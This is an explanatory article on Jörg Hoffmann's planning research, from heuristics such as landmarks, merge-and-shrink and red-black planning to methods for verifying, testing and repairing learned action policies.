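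Porteous, Sebastia and Hoffmann also worked out the order in which a plan should achieve the landmarks, and used the landmarks to split a task into smaller ones that an ordinary planner could solve in turn. Later researchers turned landmarks into heuristics. In *Landmarks Revisited*, Richter, Helmert and Westphal (2008) combined a landmark-based estimate with other heuristics, and their planner solved more tasks and found better plans. LAMA uses this approach. In the delivery task, three landmarks are missing at the start, and counting those still missing gives 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0 along the plan. This is much better than counting goals but still leaves out the drive back.

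In *Cost-Optimal Planning With Landmarks*, Karpas and Domshlak (2009) used landmarks to derive lower bounds on plan cost. In the delivery task, each action achieves at most one of the three landmarks, so every plan has at least three actions.

### Merge-and-shrink

Lower bounds matter because they let a planner guarantee a shortest plan. The standard search algorithm A* guarantees one if its heuristic never overestimates the distance to the goal. FF's heuristic can overestimate it, and h+ takes too long to compute. In 2007, Hoffmann, Malte Helmert and Patrik Haslum instead used merge-and-shrink, which keeps the delete lists and simplifies the state space.

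The method starts with a small map for each variable. The package's map has three positions, and moving the package from B to A takes two steps, into the truck and out again. This gives a lower bound of 2. *Merging* combines two maps into one that tracks both variables. Merging the truck's and the package's maps produces the full state space of six states, with the correct distance of 4.

With many variables, the combined map soon becomes too big, so the method also *shrinks* it by treating several states as one. Every real plan is still a path through the smaller map, so the distances in it are lower bounds. Their accuracy depends on which states the method groups. Suppose we have room for only five states. If we group the two goal states (package at A, truck at A or B), the distance from the start is still 4. If we group the two states with the package at B, the first drive is no longer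 needed, and the distance falls to 3.

The original paper won the best research paper award at ICAPS 2007. Hoffmann and Helmert later worked with Raz Nissim on a rule that groups states only if they behave alike, which yields exact distances in polynomial time on some benchmarks. A planner based on merge-and-shrink came second in the optimal track of the 2011 planning competition. The winner, Fast Downward Stone Soup, combines several planners, and Hoffmann also counts it among his results.

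Hoffmann notes in *Publications*, his online list of papers, that the code for *How to Relax a Bisimulation?* (2012), one of the follow-up papers, mistakenly used one parameter as an extra limit on the size of the maps, which may have affected the data.

### Red-black planning

By 2013 researchers had been trying for more than a decade to put some of the delete lists back. The best-known weakness of the relaxation is the one in the delivery task, where it overlooks that a vehicle has to drive back. Hoffmann, Emil Keyder and Haslum won the best paper award at ICAPS 2012 for one approach, which treats chosen combinations of facts as additional facts that the relaxed plan has to achieve. Michael Katz, Hoffmann and Domshlak followed a year later with red-black planning, in a paper with the title *Who Said We Need to Relax All Variables?*

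The idea is to "paint" each variable red or black. A red variable keeps every value it has had, while a black variable has only one value at a time. If we paint the truck black and the package red, the truck is no longer at A after it drives to B, so it has to go back before it can unload. The shortest plan then has four actions again. If we paint the truck red and the package black, the truck is in both places after one drive, and the shortest plan still has three actions. Painting everything red gives the ordinary delete relaxation, and painting everything black gives the original task.

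More black variables make the heuristic more accurate but also harder to compute. Katz and colleagues proved that red-black planning takes polynomial time if the number of black variables and the number of values each can have are both fixed. This guarantee is narrow because a truck's variable has more values on a larger road map. Practical heuristics therefore rely on other conditions, similar to TorchLight's. The black variables must not depend on each other in cycles, and the planner must be able to reverse their moves. It can then compute an ordinary relaxed plan and repair it. In the delivery task, the truck is at B when the package should come out at A, so the planner inserts the missing drive.

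*Red-black planning* (Domshlak, Hoffmann and Katz, 2015) compares several strategies for choosing the colours and reports that the new heuristics can significantly improve on the best planners of the time that don't require an optimal plan. Results from the 2014 planning competition support this. Katz and Hoffmann's planner Mercury, which uses a red-black heuristic, came second in the main track for such planners, was the best entry that didn't combine several planners, and won the Innovative Planner Award.

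ICAPS gave the 2013 paper its Influential Paper Award in 2026, praising its "novel technique" for "interpolating between relaxed planning and regular planning". Hoffmann's group had already used the idea beyond heuristics. In *Unchaining the Power of Partial Delete Relaxation, Part II*, Fickert, Gnad and Hoffmann (2018) searched for plans directly in the red-black version of a task. This allows any choice of black variables, since the planner no longer has to solve a complete red-black task at every state.

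### Business processes and network tests

Some of this work was used outside planning research. At SAP, Hoffmann, Ingo Weber and Frank Kraft used planning to draft business processes. SAP's developers had already modelled how the status of a business document changes with steps such as approval or rejection. These models are close to lists of preconditions and effects, so the team could translate them into PDDL, the standard input language for planners, and use a version of FF to suggest a sequence of steps.

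Core Security used a variant of Metric-FF in its product for testing networks. Each action is an attack that needs access to one computer and may give access to another, and a plan is a sequence of attacks that reaches a chosen target. An attacker who has broken into a computer usually keeps that access, so these tasks have few important delete effects and suit FF's relaxation well. But a real attacker doesn't know exactly how the network is set up, so in 2012 Hoffmann, Carlos Sarraute and Olivier Buffet used a model that includes the attacker's uncertainty.

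## Verifying and testing learned action policies

Hoffmann writes on his website that he is now primarily interested in "methods to gain trust in learned action-decision components", by which he means action policies. To build that trust, his group develops ways to explain, verify, test and visualize what a policy does.

A plan from FF is a fixed list of actions, so we can check it step by step. A policy has no such list, and a neural policy chooses its actions using thousands of numerical weights that nobody can read like a plan. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that neural policies often do badly in unfamiliar situations and are vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead them. Testing every situation is rarely possible because there may be a huge number of start states and each action may have several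 outcomes.

The newest results show some progress on small problems. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) calculated a policy's worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state, and their tool completed the analysis for 16 of 32 test cases. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues (2025) repaired policies built from decision trees, making them safer in nearly all of 13 domains. Both papers build on methods for a simpler yes-or-no question.

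### Can the policy reach an unsafe state?

Whether a policy is safe depends on a start condition and an unsafe condition. The policy is unsafe if following it from some state that meets the start condition can lead to a state that meets the unsafe condition, however unlikely the action outcomes along the way. Safety does not depend on reaching the goal, so a policy that gets stuck immediately can be safe.

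In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) present their own method for checking that a policy is safe, called policy predicate abstraction. It groups states according to which of a chosen set of conditions, called predicates, they satisfy. One group leads to another if the policy's action in at least one state of the first can result in a state of the second. Every real run of the policy follows a chain of such groups, so the policy is safe if no chain connects a start state's group to a group with an unsafe state. They also tried listing all the states the policy can reach, but this ran out of memory on every task except a small car-racing one.

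As an example, a counter *x* runs from 0 to 10, starts at 3 or less and is unsafe at 8 or more. The policy adds 1 if *x* is below 6 or equals 7, and otherwise subtracts 1. The counter climbs to 6 and then alternates between 5 and 6, so the policy is safe.

With only the predicate "*x* is at least 8", there are two groups, 0–7 and 8–10. The policy moves the counter from 7 to 8, so the group with the start states leads to the unsafe group. This is a false alarm, since the counter never gets to 7. Adding the predicate "*x* is at least 7" puts 7 in a group of its own. The counter never leaves the group 0–6, because the policy subtracts 1 at 6, and this proves that the policy is safe. Ordinary predicate abstraction, which allows every action regardless of the policy, could not prove this, since a counter that always adds 1 reaches 8.

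### Asking a solver about the network

For the counter, we can see which group leads to which, but for a neural policy the tool has to use a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of constraints. The solver checks whether the first group contains a state *s* in which action *a* is possible, *a* leads to the second group, and π(*s*) = *a*. The last condition takes the most computation because the solver has to account for the whole network.

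The networks in these experiments use rectified linear units, neurons that output max(0, *z*) for an input *z*. For each one, the solver has two cases, depending on whether *z* is positive. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has 128 of these units, so there are up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of cases.

Vinzent and colleagues found that a general-purpose solver was far too slow at this. They switched to Marabou, a solver specialised in neural networks, which allows whole-number variables to take fractional values. If Marabou finds no solution even with fractions allowed, one group does not lead to the other. If it returns a fractional solution such as *x* = 5.5, the tool runs Marabou again, once with *x* ≤ 5 and once with *x* ≥ 6, and repeats this until it finds a whole-number solution or rules one out.

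Each question involves only one decision by the network. Bounded model checking, a common alternative, covers a whole sequence of steps in one question and needs a copy of the network for each step. In the 2022 experiments it found short unsafe runs quickly, but it never got beyond seven steps except on the racing task.

A fixed policy can make verification easier because it rules out most actions in each state, so fewer groups of states are reachable. With enough predicates, this saved more time than the questions about the network took.

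### Finding the predicates automatically

The 2022 method needed a person to supply the predicates. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated this step with a loop that derives new predicates from false alarms. Whenever a chain of groups leads to an unsafe state, the tool checks whether the chain's actions could really lead there from a start state. In the counter example, the chain has a single action, "add 1", which takes no start state to 8. The tool then works backwards. For *x* to be at least 8 after adding 1, it must be at least 7 before, so "*x* is at least 7" becomes the new predicate.

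Other false alarms are due to the policy's choices. Suppose the counter can go up to 12, and at 7 the policy jumps by 5 instead of adding 1. A jump from the start state 3 would reach 8, so the chain looks realistic, but the policy adds 1 at 3 and only jumps at 7. The tool compares the two states and adds the predicate "*x* is below 7", which separates them and is again enough to prove safety.

Each round separates at least two states that were previously grouped together. Because there are finitely many states, the loop eventually finds either a proof or a real unsafe run, given enough time and memory. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration with Stanford University, continues the work on choosing predicates to suit the particular policy.

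The 2023 experiments used versions of Blocksworld, the 8-puzzle (sliding eight numbered tiles around a 3×3 grid) and a delivery task with a weak bridge. In Blocksworld, for example, a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. These are the running times for policies that ignore the cost of moves, with a limit of 12 hours:

| Task | 16 neurons per hidden layer | 32 neurons | 64 neurons |
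|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | safe, 9 seconds | safe, 13 seconds | safe, 82 seconds |
| 6 blocks | safe, 4 minutes | safe, 5 minutes | safe, 99 minutes |
| 8 blocks | safe, 8.1 hours | no result | no result |
| 8-puzzle | unsafe, 5 minutes | safe, 11.1 hours | safe, 11.7 hours |

Of the 27 policies, the tool proved 14 safe, found an unsafe run for six and gave no result for seven. Vinzent and colleagues also tried several methods in nuXmv, an established verification program that is not designed for neural networks. nuXmv proved none of the policies safe, but it found an unsafe run faster than the tool did in three of the six cases.

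Heuristic search, Hoffmann's old speciality, contributed a lot to this result. The tool uses greedy best-first search, the method FF falls back on, to look for chains to unsafe groups. Its heuristic counts the predicates whose truth value differs from what the unsafe condition requires. The tool solved 20 of the 27 cases with this heuristic and 13 without it.

### From yes or no to probabilities

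Counting every possible outcome is sometimes too strict. In the 2022 racing task, Vinzent and colleagues had to leave out the slippery road, on which any action can fail. If they had included it, all the actions could fail and cause a crash, so no policy would be safe.

The 2026 method instead checks whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state can exceed a given limit from any start state. A single unsafe run is no longer enough to show this, so the tool has to collect several runs that begin in the same state and whose probabilities together exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 20% and two unsafe runs have a probability of 15% each. If they begin in different states, they don't show that the policy breaks the limit, even though they may look like a single 30% risk when both states are in the same group.

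The tool can also narrow the range of the probability, using the groups for an upper bound and the runs it has confirmed for a lower bound. For one policy with four blocks and 16 neurons per layer, it took 18 seconds to place the worst-case probability between 37% and 41%. For one with six blocks and 32 neurons per layer, it took about four hours to place it between 27% and 30%.

In 10 of the 16 completed cases, the answer was at least 95%. Vinzent and colleagues had added dangerous random events to the tasks, such as blocks that drop onto the table, so these figures don't measure how often learned policies fail elsewhere. Among the 16 incomplete cases, five intervals were narrower than 30 percentage points, but ten ran from 10% to 100% and so gave very little information. Established probabilistic model checkers solved only one case between them.

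### Testing for avoidable mistakes

Verification often runs out of time, and an unsafe run does not show which decision was wrong. In 2022, Marcel Steinmetz, Hoffmann and nine co-authors introduced a framework for testing policies. They call a state a *bug* if the policy does worse from there than another policy could, so a state from which failure is unavoidable is not a bug.

The original framework looks for states from which the policy finds no plan or a suboptimal one. It generates test states by *fuzzing*, here random walks from the initial state. *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler et al., 2024) steers these walks towards states where the policy is likely to do badly.

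Confirming a bug is harder, because it can require computing the best possible plan, which the policy may have been meant to make unnecessary. Testers therefore use "test oracles", quicker checks that confirm some bugs and miss others. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) proposes oracles that compare policies. If another policy reaches the goal from the same state with a better plan, that state is certainly a bug.

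Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues applied the framework to safety in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (2025). Let V^π(*s*) be 1 if policy π can reach an unsafe state from *s* and 0 otherwise, and let V\*(*s*) be the lowest value that any policy achieves. A state *s* is a bug if V^π(*s*) = 1 and V\*(*s*) = 0, meaning that π can reach an unsafe state from *s* but some other policy cannot.

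If a car crashes because it accelerates towards a wall, the states long before that decision also count as bugs, since a different policy could have avoided the crash from any of them. Jain and colleagues therefore also look for *faults*, which are decisions that lead from a state where safety is still possible to one where it may no longer be. If the counter could also start at 7, adding 1 there would be a fault, because subtracting 1 would have kept it safe.

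Their fuzzing method favors outcomes that seem closer to an unsafe state, and looks further ahead when several seem equally close. They compare this search to FF's hill-climbing, which searches for a goal instead of an unsafe state. The method found many more unsafe runs than random sampling. The tool then goes backwards through each unsafe run to find the faults.

To decide whether a state still has a safe policy, Jain and colleagues had most success with TarjanSafe, a depth-first search that recognises when a policy can stay in safe cycles forever. They found that testing for safety can take fairly little computation, unlike testing for the lowest cost. But Schmalz and Jain (2026) showed in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* that TarjanSafe can take exponential time. In one family of tasks with *d* layers, each task has only 2*d*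 + 2 states, but the search has to follow all 2^*d* paths. A task with 30 layers has 62 states and over a billion paths. Their replacement algorithm takes polynomial time in the worst case and was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the original benchmarks.

Testing can show that a policy has a particular fault, and often how to avoid it, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove that the policy has no faults left.

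### Repairing tree ensembles

A tree ensemble is a set of decision trees. Each tree tests a series of conditions on the state, such as whether a variable is below some threshold, and the results lead to a leaf with a score for every action. The policy adds up each action's scores across the trees and picks the applicable action with the highest total.

This structure makes faults easier to fix than in a neural network, where any weight might affect a decision. Only one leaf per tree contributes to the decision in a given state. If "accelerate" has a total of 1.2 and "brake" has 1.0, changing the scores in these leaves by a total of slightly more than 0.2 can reverse the choice.

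Cascioli and colleagues calculate the smallest total change to the scores that makes the policy choose differently in every faulty state found so far. The change also affects other states that end at the same leaves, so one repair can fix similar faults that the tests have not found. The new choice might also be a fault, so the method repeats the testing and repair. Once the tests find no more faults, the method can try to verify the repaired policy.

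With unlimited time and memory, this loop provably ends with a safe policy if there are finitely many states and a safe policy exists. In the experiments, verification often timed out, but it proved some repaired policies safe. With very few exceptions, the repairs reduced the share of start states from which the policy was unsafe, and the policy still reached its goal from at least as many start states as before.

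### Estimating risk by simulation

In 2020, Hoffmann developed deep statistical model checking with Timo Gros, Holger Hermanns, Michaela Klauck and Steinmetz. According to the FAI Group, it analyses how a policy behaves from individual start states when chance affects the outcomes. In general, statistical model checking estimates probabilities by running a system many times.

The number of runs needed depends on the precision and confidence we want, not on the size of the network. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a probability to within ε with an error risk of at most δ takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent runs, or 18,445 for a precision of one percentage point and 95% confidence. This makes the approach practical for policies that are too large to verify. But the estimate applies only to the start state we tested and the probabilities we assumed, and a very rare disaster may never occur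 in the runs.

### What verification requires

A proof of safety depends on the accuracy of the model it uses. The verification tool needs a formal description of every action and its outcomes, which is realistic for a puzzle or a warehouse but much harder for city traffic. If the description leaves out ice on the road, the proof does not cover icy roads.

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) also criticises the 2022 method for requiring hand-chosen predicates and access to the network's internals, and for relying on optimisations that mostly suit one type of neuron. The refinement loop has since removed the need to choose predicates by hand, but the other restrictions remain. Scale is probably the most serious limitation. All the neural policies in the 2022, 2023 and 2026 experiments had two hidden layers of at most 64 neurons, whereas large language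 models have billions of weights.

### Projects and workshops

The DFG supported all three verification papers through CPEC, a collaborative research centre for "perspicuous", or understandable, software systems. The FAI Group lists CPEC's funding period as January 2019 to December 2026. TUPLES, an EU project on trustworthy planning and scheduling that ended in September 2025, also supported the 2023 paper. A DFG research training group, Neuroexplicit Models of Language, Vision, Action, runs from 2023 to 2028.

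The FAI Group calls neural networks combined with search "a key recipe" for planning, on a research page for students that it does not update regularly. It is more sceptical about using networks alone to generate text, arguing that they can imitate a style but have little control over the content. Its Minecraft project therefore uses planning to structure the instructions. Today's language models have weakened that argument, but checking that an instruction is correct still requires some model of the task.

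Hoffmann co-chairs an ICAPS workshop series on this subject. It was called Reliable Data-Driven Planning and Scheduling until 2024 and became Reliable Planning and Learning in 2025.
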